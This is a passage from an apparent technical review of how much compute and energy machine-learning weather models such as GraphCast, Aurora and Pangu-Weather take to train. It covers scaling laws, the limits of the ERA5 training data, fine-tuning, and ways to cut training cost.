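Subramanian and colleagues are an exception. They estimate that training the 15 models in their main series of experiments took about 4,000 GPU-hours, and that testing settings took roughly 2,000 more. Their largest model took another 5,000. The whole project therefore used at least 11,000 GPU-hours, about half as many device-hours as GraphCast's final run. Final training accounts for less than 2% of the total if the 204-million-parameter model is considered the product, or about 45% if the largest model is.

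*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese AI developers that disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the FLOPs used, a plausible range of chip speeds and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The results are uncertain, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models.

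If the same shares applied to Pangu-Weather, its development would have taken between 270,000 and 650,000 kilowatt-hours instead of 62,000, but there are good reasons to doubt that they do. They are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu point out that chips do less arithmetic per dollar during research because experiments involve more waiting and more failed jobs. Idle chips also draw less power than busy ones, so the final runs' share of the energy is probably higher than their share of the spending. The companies' research budgets also include work such as generating synthetic text, which has no obvious equivalent for a modeller who trains on ERA5. The multiplier for weather models could therefore be well below four, although it was far above ten for the one project with published figures.

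Research that compares existing models also adds to the total. Yu and colleagues used over 430,000 GPU-hours to compare five designs, nearly as much chip time as all the original developers' training runs in the table combined (about 468,000 device-hours).

### ERA5 and the cost of the training data

The training figures also leave out the production of ERA5, which took about as much computing as 83,000 physics-based forecasts. Colfescu and colleagues recommend dividing such shared computing among all the applications that use the data, without double counting. This is reasonable in principle but hard to do, because nobody knows how many projects will eventually use ERA5. Training one more model on the existing data also adds almost no computing to the reanalysis itself. Colfescu and colleagues add that physics-based models required one-off development and tuning too, so it would be unfair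 to count such earlier work only for the data-driven models.

### Models without usable figures

Mozaffari and colleagues list no training compute for three of the twelve models they survey: FengWu (Shanghai AI Laboratory), NeuralGCM (Google and several partners) and FuXi (Fudan University). FuXi's figure may be missing because of the paper the survey cites, rather than because the developers didn't report it. The survey cites a 2025 paper about a system that forecasts directly from observations, but the original FuXi model appeared in a different paper in 2023.

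Two more entries are incomplete. For ClimaX, a model from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, the survey gives 80 V100s for pre-training but no training time. For Aardvark Weather, which works from raw observations, it gives 100 hours on A100s but not the number of chips. That training would use 28 kilowatt-hours on one chip and about 1,800 on 64. This leaves seven of the twelve entries with enough information to estimate the energy of the main training run.

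When a model's training figures are missing, people are likely to estimate them from its parameter count, but for models with known figures, this estimate can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### Who can afford to train a model

High training costs also limit who can build weather models. Mozaffari and colleagues observe that nearly all the leading ones come from national public centres working with a few technology companies, such as Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Huawei. Their list of 22 selected computing centres for weather and climate modelling includes none in Africa or South America. They argue that countries without such facilities will end up using models they cannot check or adapt to their own climate risks.

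Electricity is a small part of the cost of training. Keisler paid about $370 to rent an A100 for 5.5 days, or $2.80 an hour. At that price, Aurora's pre-training would cost about $38,000, while its 3,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity would cost $760 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Training the 204-million-parameter transformer would cost about $540 at the same rental price. FourCastNet 3 would cost $130,000 to $270,000 at the range of prices Denain and Wu use.

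Many universities could pay for one run at the lower end of this range. It is much harder to pay for dozens of experiments beforehand, store terabytes of training data and find staff who can keep hundreds of chips working together. FourCastNet 3 needed 1,024 H100s at the same time for more than three days. In 2022, Keisler produced a useful global forecast alone with one chip, but only on a one-degree grid, and the model was the least accurate of the six that Colfescu and colleagues scored.

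## How much forecast skill extra parameters and compute buy

Larger networks trained for longer make better forecasts, up to a point, but the improvement is slow. In the most thorough set of experiments so far, ten times the compute cut the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of a six-hour forecast by a little over a fifth. For networks trained only on ERA5, the error stopped falling at this rate somewhere between 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, less than a third of the compute used to train GraphCast.

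### Scaling laws and equal-compute curves

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that gives a model's error as a power of its parameter count, its amount of training or its compute. For the amount of training, the usual form is

$$L=\alpha D^{-\beta}$$

where *L* is the loss on held-out data, *D* is the amount of data the network has processed, counting repeats, and *α* and *β* are constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and *β* is its steepness. If *β* is 0.5, ten times the training divides the loss by about 3.2. The loss is a squared error, so the RMSE falls by a factor of only 1.8.

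This formula covers one quantity at a time, but a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between more parameters and more training samples. In an ordinary transformer, compute is proportional to parameters times samples, so doubling the parameters halves the number of samples the network can train on. A network that is too small stops improving early, however long it trains, while one that is too large uses up the budget before its parameters get close to their best values.

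To find the best size, researchers pick a compute budget and train networks of several sizes, stopping each when it has used exactly that budget. Plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count N, the final losses form a U. Fitting a parabola,

$$L=p(\log N)^2+q\log N+r$$

puts the lowest point at log N = −*q*/2*p*. Researchers call the network at this point compute-optimal. Repeating the exercise at other budgets gives a series of best sizes, and a power law through them predicts the best size for budgets nobody has tried.

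### Early experiments on a coarse grid

One early comparison suggested that extra parameters soon stop improving forecasts. In *Comparing and Contrasting DLWP Backbones on Navier-Stokes and Atmospheric Dynamics*, Karlbauer, Maddix and colleagues (2024) trained 179 weather networks three times each, from different random starting values. The networks had between 50,000 and 128 million parameters, and each run made 30 passes through the same data. To keep the compute for 537 training runs manageable, the team used a 5.625-degree grid with 2,048 points and predicted only eight variables. A state on this grid has about 16,000 values, compared with 74 million in the high-resolution data that Subramanian and colleagues used.

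In every architecture, the error in 500 hPa geopotential fell at first as the network grew. In all but U-Net, the error then rose once the network passed a certain size, which differed between architectures. U-Net kept improving up to the largest size tested. GraphCast's design was the most accurate of the small networks but gained less than others from extra parameters.

These turning points probably have more to do with the training than with network size. Karlbauer and colleagues report that the error of the oversized networks stalled during training, and they suspect that the optimisation got stuck. One likely cause is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Karlbauer and colleagues started most of their runs at 0.001. Yu and colleagues found that GraphCast and SFNO became unstable at that rate on the finer 0.25-degree grid, and lowered it to 0.0001.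 Subramanian and colleagues also found that larger networks needed lower rates. Karlbauer and colleagues tried other settings in only a few cases, and scaling was not the main purpose of their study. Their results still show that adding parameters without retuning the training can increase both the compute and the error.

### Five designs on the full grid

Yu and colleagues trained Aurora, AIFS, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and SFNO at many sizes on the 0.25-degree grid. They used six-hourly ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020 and scored every network with the same loss on data from 2021. In each design, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of training. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents of these power laws.

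| Model | Sizes tested (million parameters) | Exponent *β* | Ten times the training divides the loss by | Equivalent fall in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 162 and 365 | 0.51 | 3.2 | 44% |
| AIFS | 38 and 81 | 0.46 | 2.9 | 41% |
| Pangu-Weather | 459 and 798 | 0.43 | 2.7 | 39% |
| GraphCast | 19 and 34 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 34% |
| SFNO | 289 and 515 | 0.34 | 2.2 | 32% |

The exponents don't follow parameter count. The AIFS networks had less than a sixth of the parameters of the SFNO networks but gained more from longer training, and Pangu-Weather, with the most parameters, came third.

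All these exponents describe the beginning of training. Yu and colleagues measured the data in terabytes, and by their figures 3,000 steps of 16 samples come to about 40 terabytes. At that rate, 100 terabytes is about 120,000 samples, whereas GraphCast's original training took about 12 million forecast steps. Error falls fastest early in training, so extrapolating these trends to a hundred times more data would be risky. The models' ranking changed even within the range the study covered. GraphCast had the lowest loss after 30 terabytes, and Aurora had the lowest after 100.

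The team also varied the number of parameters while holding the amount of training fixed. Larger networks did better in all five designs. GraphCast reached the lowest loss for a given number of parameters, but this does not save energy, because it does much more arithmetic per parameter than the others.

Extra parameters improved Pangu-Weather only a little when it was trained on 15 terabytes of data and more when it was trained on 30, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a sign that a network needs enough data before extra parameters help. However, Pangu-Weather's parameter count includes large position tables that involve almost no arithmetic, so an exponent fitted to that count can't be compared with those of the other four models.

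### The best size for a compute budget

Subramanian and colleagues mapped the trade-off between size and training length most completely. They trained 15 sizes of a plain transformer, from 0.7 to 457 million parameters, and compared them at ten budgets from 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs. Every budget had a clear best size. Writing N* for the best parameter count, *S** for the best number of samples and *C* for the compute, they found

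$$N^*\propto C^{0.584},\qquad S^*\propto C^{0.431}$$

With ten times the compute, the best network has about 3.8 times (10<sup>0.584</sup>) as many parameters and trains on about 2.7 times (10<sup>0.431</sup>) as many samples. The two factors multiply to roughly ten, matching the increase in compute.

Turning the first formula around gives the compute that a developer will use for a network of a given size:

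$$C\propto N^{1/0.584}\approx N^{1.7}$$

Doubling the parameters then multiplies the training compute by 3.3, and increasing them tenfold multiplies it by about 52. With a fixed number of training samples, a tenfold increase in parameters would take only ten times the compute. An estimate of training compute from parameter count therefore depends heavily on how the developer chose the length of training.

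The weather result lies between two results for language models. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grows with compute as *C*<sup>0.73</sup>, so ten times the parameters takes about 23 times the compute. According to Kiefer and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues later revised this, recommending that size and data increase together, which makes the factor about 100.

The loss of the best network at each compute budget *C* fell as *C*<sup>−0.217</sup>. Ten times the compute therefore reduced the squared error by 39% and the RMSE by 22%. At this rate, halving the RMSE would take about 600 times the compute. The exponents hardly changed when Subramanian and colleagues repeated the analysis with a loss that gives some variables more weight.

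The bottom of the U also became flatter as the budget grew. At 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, the power law gives a best size of about 150 million parameters, while Subramanian and colleagues treat their 204-million-parameter network as the closest to the optimum. Near a flat bottom, networks of rather different sizes reach almost the same skill for the same compute, so it is hard to infer a network's skill or compute from its parameter count.

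### Where ERA5 runs out

Larger compute budgets require more training samples, but the training years contain only about 333,000 hourly states, and consecutive hours are very similar. The table shows how many times a compute-optimal network would pass through these states. Subramanian and colleagues trained the networks in the last two rows. The other rows are calculated from their power law for network size and the standard rule for a transformer's compute.

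| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters (millions) | Samples | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2.6 | 59,000 | 0.2 |
| 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 10 | 150,000 | 0.5 |
| 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 39 | 400,000 | 1.2 |
| 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 150 | 1.0 million | 3 |
| 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 385 | 1.95 million | 6 |
| 2.25 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1,240 | 4.6 million | 14 |

The first pass through the data ends at about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs, a small amount of compute even for a university. With repeated data, the loss kept following the power law up to 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs.

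Subramanian and colleagues used their two largest networks, with 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters, to test whether the power law would hold at higher compute budgets. They chose the sizes to match the law's predictions, but both networks fell short of the predicted skill. A network with 115 million parameters had reached a loss of 0.0068 on held-out data with 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs. Continuing the power law from that point gives a loss of about 0.0041 for the smaller of the two networks and 0.0027 for the larger, but both levelled off at around 0.005.

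The extra training therefore brought little improvement for the compute and electricity it used. By the same calculation, the loss at 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs was just under 0.006. The largest run used 37.5 times as much compute and an estimated 26 times as much electricity, but it reduced the squared error by perhaps 15%, where the law predicted 54%. RMSE fell by about 7 or 8%.

Subramanian and colleagues blame the limited data because the loss on the training years kept falling, almost to the predicted level, while the loss on the held-out year stalled. The two losses had stayed close together in the smaller networks. Such a gap usually indicates overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. When the team retrained the largest network with stronger safeguards against overfitting, the gap narrowed, but the held-out loss levelled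 off near 0.006, slightly worse than before, and they stopped the run early.

This is good evidence of overfitting, but it does not prove that more data would restore the predicted gains. A six-hour forecast has some minimum error, because ERA5 contains errors and its grid misses small-scale weather, so the error cannot keep following a power law towards zero. Subramanian and colleagues also did not have the resources to tune the learning rate of the largest network, and they accept that better settings might have helped somewhat.

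### Adding other data

*A foundation model for the Earth system* (2025), the *Nature* paper on Aurora, reports training the model on more than a million hours of data, about three times as many as Subramanian and colleagues had. The data extended beyond ERA5, and most of it came from simulations by weather and climate models. Aurora's developers found that pre-training on several datasets gave better forecasts than pre-training on one, and that error fell predictably as the network grew. The largest ERA5 run used 4.6 million samples, which took 14 passes through its data. With a million hours of data, it would have taken fewer than five.

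Aurora's results fit the explanation that ERA5 is too small for very large networks, though they don't test it directly. Subramanian and colleagues object that Aurora's developers did not look for the best size at each budget, measured compute in GPU time instead of FLOPs, and included data on air pollution and the state of the sea. Measuring GPU time is hardly a weakness when assessing environmental impact, because electricity use follows device-hours more closely than FLOPs. The missing search for the best size matters more, because without it nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from Aurora's 1.3 billion parameters and how much a smaller network would have gained from the same GPU time.

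Producing simulated data also takes compute, which should count as training compute if a developer orders new simulations to train a larger network.

### More parameters or longer training

Yu and colleagues advise developers to train smaller networks for longer instead of adding parameters. Subramanian and colleagues' scaling exponents seem to favor adding parameters, since the best network size grows slightly faster with compute than the best number of samples. Accounting for the range of compute resolves most of this disagreement.

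Yu and colleagues worked with budgets of up to about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs. At that budget, the plain transformer formula gives a best size of roughly 13 million parameters. Of the 15 versions of Aurora they trained, 13 were larger than this, some more than 20 times larger. The formula applies only loosely to Aurora, which has a different design, but most of these networks were probably too big for their budgets. Both studies indicate that a smaller network with more training does better in such cases.

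Yu and colleagues' curves are consistent with this explanation. For GraphCast and AIFS, they saw mainly the side of the U where longer training still helps. They could not explore the curves fully because memory limited network width to 512 and Aurora's design does not allow widths below 64.

Architecture explains some of the remaining difference. Pangu-Weather's loss depended almost entirely on the amount of training, with no clear best model size at any compute budget. Both teams used the 0.25-degree grid, so resolution can't explain the difference between them. Resolution may help explain why Karlbauer and colleagues saw networks stop improving at much smaller sizes, since a map with 2,048 points contains far less for a network to learn.

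Subramanian and colleagues compared the best networks at several compute budgets on forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. All of them captured the storm one day ahead. Three and five days ahead, the larger networks produced a realistic cyclone, while the networks from the smaller budgets failed to capture the storm, and two of them produced maps with visible seams between patches. Those two had trained for fewer than 10,000 steps, and the seams disappeared when the same networks trained for longer, so an observer could easily mistake an effect of short training for an effect of size.

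### Width and depth

A developer can add parameters by making each layer wider or by adding layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that this choice makes little difference in language models. Yu and colleagues compared a wider and a narrower network of similar size in each of their five designs, and the wider one performed better in all five. GraphCast and SFNO worked well even with a single layer in the main part of the network. Yu and colleagues conclude that modellers should prioritise width, and suggest that a nearly linear calculation may be enough for a six-hour forecast.

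The paired networks had similar parameter counts but not always similar compute, which makes the comparison less even. Arithmetic in AIFS depends far more on width than on depth. By Yu and colleagues' formulas, the wider AIFS network, with 28.0 million parameters, did about three times as much arithmetic per step as the narrower one, with 26.7 million. For GraphCast, the factor was about 1.5. The two Pangu-Weather networks had the same number of layers, so that pair shows only that a wider network outperforms a narrower one.

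The fairest test of width against depth comes from two versions of Aurora that did about the same amount of arithmetic. One had a width of 128 and 96 layers, counting the encoder and decoder, and the other had a width of 256 and 24 layers. The wider one was more accurate.

Subramanian and colleagues held both parameters and compute nearly constant, and trained each of these networks for 20,000 steps:

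| Width | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 5 | 145 | 0.0086 |
| 1,024 | 12 | 153 | 0.0075 |
| 768 | 22 | 158 | 0.0074 |
| 512 | 48 | 152 | 0.0077 |

The error varied by only 4% among networks with 12 to 48 layers, but the five-layer network did clearly worse. Unlike Yu and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues found a slight advantage for deeper networks, and they suggest that the plain design and larger budgets might explain the difference.

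The Aurora result does not really conflict with this table, because a network with 96 layers and a width of 128 is far narrower than any in the table. Each patch in the plain transformer contains 1,136 numbers, which a network of that width would have to compress into 128 before doing anything else, and extra layers can't recover the information lost. Subramanian and colleagues mention this kind of bottleneck as a possible explanation, though neither team tested it. Together, the two studies suggest that very narrow networks and very shallow transformers do badly, and that the choice of width and depth hardly affects skill between those extremes.

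### Differences between variables

Extra compute improves forecasts of some variables much more than others. Subramanian and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each of their 71 variables. With ten times the compute, squared error fell by about 60% for pressure and geopotential, 43% for wind and temperature, and 35 to 38% for most measures of moisture. They suggest, but did not test, that geopotential improves fastest because it varies smoothly from place to place, while moisture has a lot of fine detail.

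These differences affect how much a larger model seems to be worth. The error in 500 hPa geopotential, the main score usually reported, is among those that fall fastest with compute, so extra training looks more worthwhile to someone who judges a model by that score than to someone who needs humidity forecasts.

The best model can also depend on the variable. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Aurora had the lowest error for wind ten metres above the ground, but GraphCast had the lowest for temperature at two metres. The largest GraphCast network in that comparison had 34 million parameters and the largest Aurora network had 365 million. GraphCast's loss function gives extra weight to two-metre temperature, which may explain its lead. If so, this weighting, which adds no parameters and almost no arithmetic, affected accuracy for that variable more than a tenfold difference in size did.

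### Weaker gains at longer lead times

All the scaling laws so far are for six-hour forecasts, but people mostly use these models to forecast several days ahead. Kiefer and colleagues ran ten-day forecasts with each of the transformers that Subramanian and colleagues had trained, starting one every 12 hours from 2018 to 2022. They then fitted a new power law between compute and error at each lead time.

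More training compute reduced the error at every lead time, but it helped less with longer forecasts. The exponent relating error to compute was furthest from zero for the shortest forecasts and moved steadily closer to zero after the first day or two, so the same increase in compute brings a smaller percentage improvement on day ten than on day one. This is probably because small errors in the starting state grow until they dominate the forecast, and a better network can do little about them.

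The power law also fitted less well at longer lead times. The fit was almost perfect at six hours, worst at around eight days and somewhat better at ten. For individual variables, it broke down most often at long lead times, particularly for humidity at high altitude, north–south wind near the ground and some levels of temperature and geopotential. The weak exponent can explain part of a poor fit, because random variation between networks stands out more when compute has little effect. Either way, a developer can't safely use a law fitted to six-hour forecasts to predict how much a larger training run will improve next week's forecast.

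These networks had been trained only on single six-hour steps. When Subramanian and colleagues finished the training with four-step rollouts, errors at longer lead times fell for networks of every size they tried, and the larger networks kept their advantage. Nobody has yet refitted the power laws at each lead time for networks trained this way, so extra compute may improve ten-day forecasts more than Kiefer and colleagues found.

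## Ways to cut the cost of training without losing skill

The largest savings in training come from using a coarser grid or starting with a pretrained network. Cutting the number of parameters saves much less by itself. In a study of Pangu-Weather, the network that took less compute to train had more parameters than the original.

### Small models on coarse grids

KAI-α, the small model from Cheon and colleagues, forecasts daily averages of 66 weather variables on a 2.5-degree grid. It is a convolutional network, which updates each grid point from the points around it and uses the same weights everywhere. It has about 7 million parameters and trained in 12 hours on one Nvidia L40S chip. If the chip drew 250 watts, the run used about 3 kilowatt-hours, a thousandth of the estimate for GraphCast.

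Very little of this saving comes from the small number of parameters. A forward pass takes 157 billion FLOPs, close to two operations per parameter at each of the grid's 10,368 points. GraphCast's forward pass takes 190 times as many, but its grid has 100 times as many points. KAI-α also trained on fewer examples. Its 37 years of daily averages, repeated up to 150 times, make about 2 million, compared with GraphCast's 12.1 million forecast steps. The gap in total training arithmetic is therefore roughly

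$$1{,}100\approx 100\ (\text{grid})\times 1.9\ (\text{network})\times 6\ (\text{length of training})$$

Even the factor of 1.9 may be too generous. KAI-α's widest convolutions span 11 grid points, or 27.5 degrees. On the 0.25-degree grid they would span less than three degrees, so the network would probably need more layers to connect weather in distant places.

In tests on 2018 data, KAI-α had a lower RMSE than Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and ECMWF's physics-based model for nearly every variable and lead time up to ten days. But the comparison favours KAI-α because it forecasts daily averages, which leave out the day-night cycle and much short-lived detail and are therefore easier to predict. Cheon and colleagues do not describe averaging the other models' forecasts. They also interpolated KAI-α's output to a 1.5-degree grid, which smooths it further, and its lead was largest at seven to ten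 days, when smooth forecasts have the greatest advantage. The scores are good evidence of large-scale skill, but they don't show that a model with 7 million parameters can replace GraphCast.

Replacing the simple function applied between KAI-α's layers with a smoother one improved its forecasts with almost no extra arithmetic. The correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal Z500, seven days ahead, rose from 0.692 to 0.721. An earlier change, keeping the full grid throughout the network, had raised the correlation from 0.646 to 0.692 but increased the arithmetic more than 14-fold.

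ArchesWeather, by Couairon and colleagues, uses a 1.5-degree grid. The table compares its medium-sized version, ArchesWeather-M, with two models that use the full 0.25-degree grid. A later version, ArchesWeatherGen, generates ensembles.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Grid points | Device-hours | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAI-α | 7 | 10,368 | 12 | L40S |
| ArchesWeather-M | 84 | about 29,000 | 120 | A100 |
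| Transformer by Subramanian and colleagues | 204 | about 1.04 million | 192 | A100 |
| GraphCast | 36.7 | about 1.04 million | 21,504 | TPU v4 |

ArchesWeather-M has more than twice as many parameters as GraphCast but took less than a hundredth as many device-hours to train. The transformer took only 60% more A100 time to train than ArchesWeather-M, although the transformer's grid has 36 times as many points. Developers can therefore limit training compute without giving up resolution.

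The ArchesWeather figures come from a comparison in the KAI-α paper, which also lists 240 device-hours for FuXi and about 13,000 for FengWu. The survey by Mozaffari and colleagues omits the training compute of both models. The KAI-α paper's conversion of these times to V100-days is unreliable because it treats an A100 as three V100s for some models and as one for others.

A forecast on a coarse grid cannot show small weather features, even if its average error is low. At the equator, neighbouring points are about 280 kilometres apart on KAI-α's grid and 170 on ArchesWeather's, which is too far apart to show the core of a tropical cyclone.

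### Rebuilding Pangu-Weather

In *Architectural insights into and training methodology optimization of Pangu-Weather*, To, Quinting and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of Huawei's design justify the compute they need. Because the full-size network takes so much compute to train, they used the smaller "Lite" version, whose patches measure eight grid points by eight instead of four by four. They trained it on 11 years of six-hourly data to forecast 24 hours ahead, then varied the design. The table gives the mean absolute error on held-out data, with all variables standardised.

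| Version | Parameters (millions) | Passes through the data | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lite design | 44.6 | 360 | 0.143 |
| Simpler position terms | 24.3 | 300 | 0.143 |
| One position list added at the start | 24.3 | 358 | 0.152 |
| Two-dimensional | 57.2 | 263 | 0.148 |
| Deeper | 108.9 | 346 | 0.143 |

In the two-dimensional version, each token contains all 13 pressure levels instead of two, and the network compares tokens only within a horizontal window. Each window therefore holds 72 tokens instead of 144. The team also widened the network, which left it with 28% more parameters than the original. Even so, each pass through the data took 10.6 GPU-hours instead of 11.3, and training needed fewer passes. The full run therefore took about 2,800 GPU-hours instead of 4,100, a saving of 31%. To and colleagues put the general saving at 20 to 30%.

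In this comparison, the two-dimensional network's lowest error was 3.5% higher than the original's, but the two-dimensional network was easier to train. At the other batch sizes tested, the original design often failed to reach a good result, and a failed run wastes all the electricity it uses.

Simplifying the position terms cut the parameter count by 46% ("nearly 40 %" in the paper's abstract) with no loss of accuracy. The amount of computation hardly changed, because these terms account for little of it. The only likely saving is from making 17% fewer passes through the data during training, but that reduction could be chance, since the outcome of training depends partly on the random starting values.

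Two changes to the training procedure saved more than the change to the position terms. The first varied the weight of each variable in the loss over a cycle of 100 passes, emphasizing wind first because it takes longest to learn. With this schedule, the two-dimensional network needed about 30% fewer passes to reach a given accuracy, and its final error fell to 0.131, the lowest in the study.

The second was a smaller batch. With 16 examples per step instead of 720, training could finish in 28% as many passes through the data. Each pass of the two-dimensional network also took 7.7 GPU-hours instead of 10.6, so a complete run would need only about a fifth of the original GPU-hours. But the effect was erratic. A batch of 32 gave a worse result than 16 or 64, which To and colleagues could not explain.

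These results may not fully apply to the published Pangu-Weather. The team's full-size reproduction was less accurate than Huawei's network, and for Z500 it was also less accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model. To and colleagues accept that the original design might do much better than the cheaper ones with the right settings, but finding those settings would take many training runs.

### Adapting GraphCast to Canadian data

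Weather centres can avoid most of the energy and compute used in training by adapting an existing network. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (Subich, 2024) adapted GraphCast to the analyses that Canada's weather service uses to start its own forecasts. The unmodified network made poor forecasts from these analyses, partly because they represent moisture in the stratosphere very differently from ERA5.

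Fine-tuning GraphCast on two and a half years of Canadian data took 37.4 GPU-days on four A100s. That is about 900 device-hours, or 4% of the time needed for the original training. By the same rule as before, this is about 250 kilowatt-hours instead of 2,900. The model kept the same number of parameters, all still adjustable. The saving came from shorter training, with about 380,000 forecast steps instead of 12.1 million.

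The table shows how the error in five-day Z500 forecasts fell as the rollouts became longer. Canada's physics-based forecast had an error of 364 m²/s².

| Forecast length in training | Examples | Hours on four GPUs | Five-day error afterwards (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 379 |
| 6 hours | 92,160 | 34 | 339 |
| 12 hours, then 24 hours | 30,720 | 47 | 321 |
| 48 hours | 10,240 | 61 | 314 |
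| 72 hours | 10,240 | 82 | 310 |

The last two stages took 64% of the time but brought only 15% of the improvement. Both also made the forecasts blurrier, especially the final one. A centre interested mainly in the first five days could stop after the 24-hour stage and save almost two-thirds of the compute. For ten-day forecasts the long stages are harder to skip, because the error fell below that of the unmodified GraphCast only after them.

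Subich also ran the same procedure on recent ERA5 data, to which GraphCast was already suited. Forecasts improved modestly at short lead times, but the ten-day Z500 error rose from 745 to 810 m²/s², probably because the model overfitted to such a short period. Subich had expected GraphCast not to overfit, since it has too few parameters to store even one state of the atmosphere. Fine-tuning can thus adapt a network to a new analysis system with little compute, but it risks making forecasts worse when the network already suits its data.

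Reuse also depends on what developers publish. Google DeepMind released GraphCast's parameters but not its training code, so Subich had to recreate the techniques that fit training into limited memory.

### Building a new model from old parts

Bailie, Mukkavilli and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Graph Networks for Accurate Weather Forecasting via Lightweight Training*, took reuse further by building a new design, HiFlowCast, largely from the trained parts of an earlier graph network. They kept some parts fixed, continued training others, and started from random numbers only in the part that adds information about sunlight. Training HiFlowCast took one pass through the data on a single A100, while training such a network from scratch takes 100 to 200 passes.

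The hundredfold saving does not count the training of the earlier network. Leaving it out is reasonable if that network already exists and has other uses, but anyone who had to train it first would save nothing.

HiFlowCast works on a very coarse 5.625-degree grid. Across all variables, its RMSE 13 days ahead was 5.4% lower than the best earlier model's in the comparison. One day ahead, it was only about 1% lower than that of a GraphCast trained on the same grid. For the most extreme 1% of values, errors 13 days ahead were 4 to 5% lower for temperature but 7 to 14% higher for wind. An ensemble version did better on wind but worse on temperature, and takes much more computing to run.

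Bailie and colleagues used CodeCarbon to measure energy use of 0.067 kilowatt-hours for HiFlowCast and 0.94 for the ensemble version. These figures are labelled as training cost in the table's caption, but according to the accompanying text they cover one year of evaluation. HiFlowCast's running time of three and a half minutes also fits evaluation better. The figures therefore can't confirm the saving in training energy.

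### Why training few parameters saves so little

A developer can also freeze a large network and train only a small addition to it. This can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of thousands, but it cuts the arithmetic needed for training by a factor of three at most.

Ordinary training uses six operations per parameter per token, and freezing a weight is only guaranteed to remove the two that calculate its correction. Every example must still pass forward through the whole network. If any trainable parts lie near the input, the error must also pass back through the frozen layers to reach them.

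| What the developer trains | Forward pass | Carrying the error back | Correcting weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Small additions throughout | 2 | 2 | almost 0 | about 4 |
| A small addition at the output | 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 | about 2 |

Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes*, froze Aurora's 1.3 billion parameters and trained a small output network, or decoder, for each new variable, such as soil moisture or evaporation. Each decoder has around 300,000 parameters, about 1/4,000 of Aurora's total. Training took 50% less time and used 35% less memory than fine-tuning all of Aurora. The operation count allows a time saving of up to two-thirds, and the time spent loading data and running the decoders may explain the difference.

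The decoders were also less accurate. For six-hour forecasts, their RMSE was about 10% higher than the fully fine-tuned model's for runoff, more than twice as high for potential evaporation and about 11 times as high for soil moisture. Lehmann and colleagues found that decoders work best for variables closely related to those in Aurora's original training. Soil moisture depends partly on rain that fell weeks earlier, which may be why a network given only the recent state of the atmosphere predicts it poorly.

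A frozen network's output for a given example never changes, so a developer could calculate it once and store it instead of recalculating it on each of the ten passes through the data. For Aurora, the stored output would be about 265 million numbers per example, or roughly 9 terabytes for the 17,000 training examples at two bytes per number. Whether this saves energy depends on how efficiently the computer can read that much data.

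*Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents WeatherPEFT, a method that adds a few extra tokens before each block of a pre-trained transformer and updates only the parameters that matter most for the new task. It matched full fine-tuning overall on three tasks and did better at forecasting regional rainfall, while similar methods developed for language and images fell short.

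WeatherPEFT probably saves more storage than electricity, because a centre with many tasks can keep one copy of the large network and a small set of changes for each task. The extra tokens add some computation, and finding the most important parameters requires calculating how the loss responds to each candidate, which is much of the work that freezing the network is meant to avoid.

Full fine-tuning can be the better choice when accuracy matters, and it may still be better than training from scratch. Dainelli and colleagues report that the fine-tuned Aurora outperformed the same design trained from scratch by an average of 54% on air-quality forecasts.

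### Training schedules

Most weather models train with a learning rate that falls gradually and reaches its lowest value at the planned end of the run. A developer who wants to compare short and long training has to start a new run for each length, because stopping a long run early leaves the learning rate too high.

Subramanian and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant and lowered it to zero only in the last 5% of training, a phase called the cooldown. To train for longer, they returned to the parameters saved just before the cooldown and continued at the constant rate. Testing budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute would take 15 units with separate runs, but about 8.4 with one continuous run and four cooldowns, a saving of 44%.

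With a 115-million-parameter network, a constant learning rate followed by a cooldown gave a lower error on held-out data than the gradual schedule at every training length tested. Cooldowns longer than 5% of training brought little further benefit.

The cooldown can also adapt one partly trained network to different uses. Rollouts during this phase improve longer forecasts but blur them. A loss that rewards realistic fine detail kept the forecasts sharper, with almost no change in RMSE. A developer can produce both versions while running the main part of training only once. The schedule saves little for someone who needs only one model and already knows how long to train it, so its main benefit is in the experiments that precede a final run.

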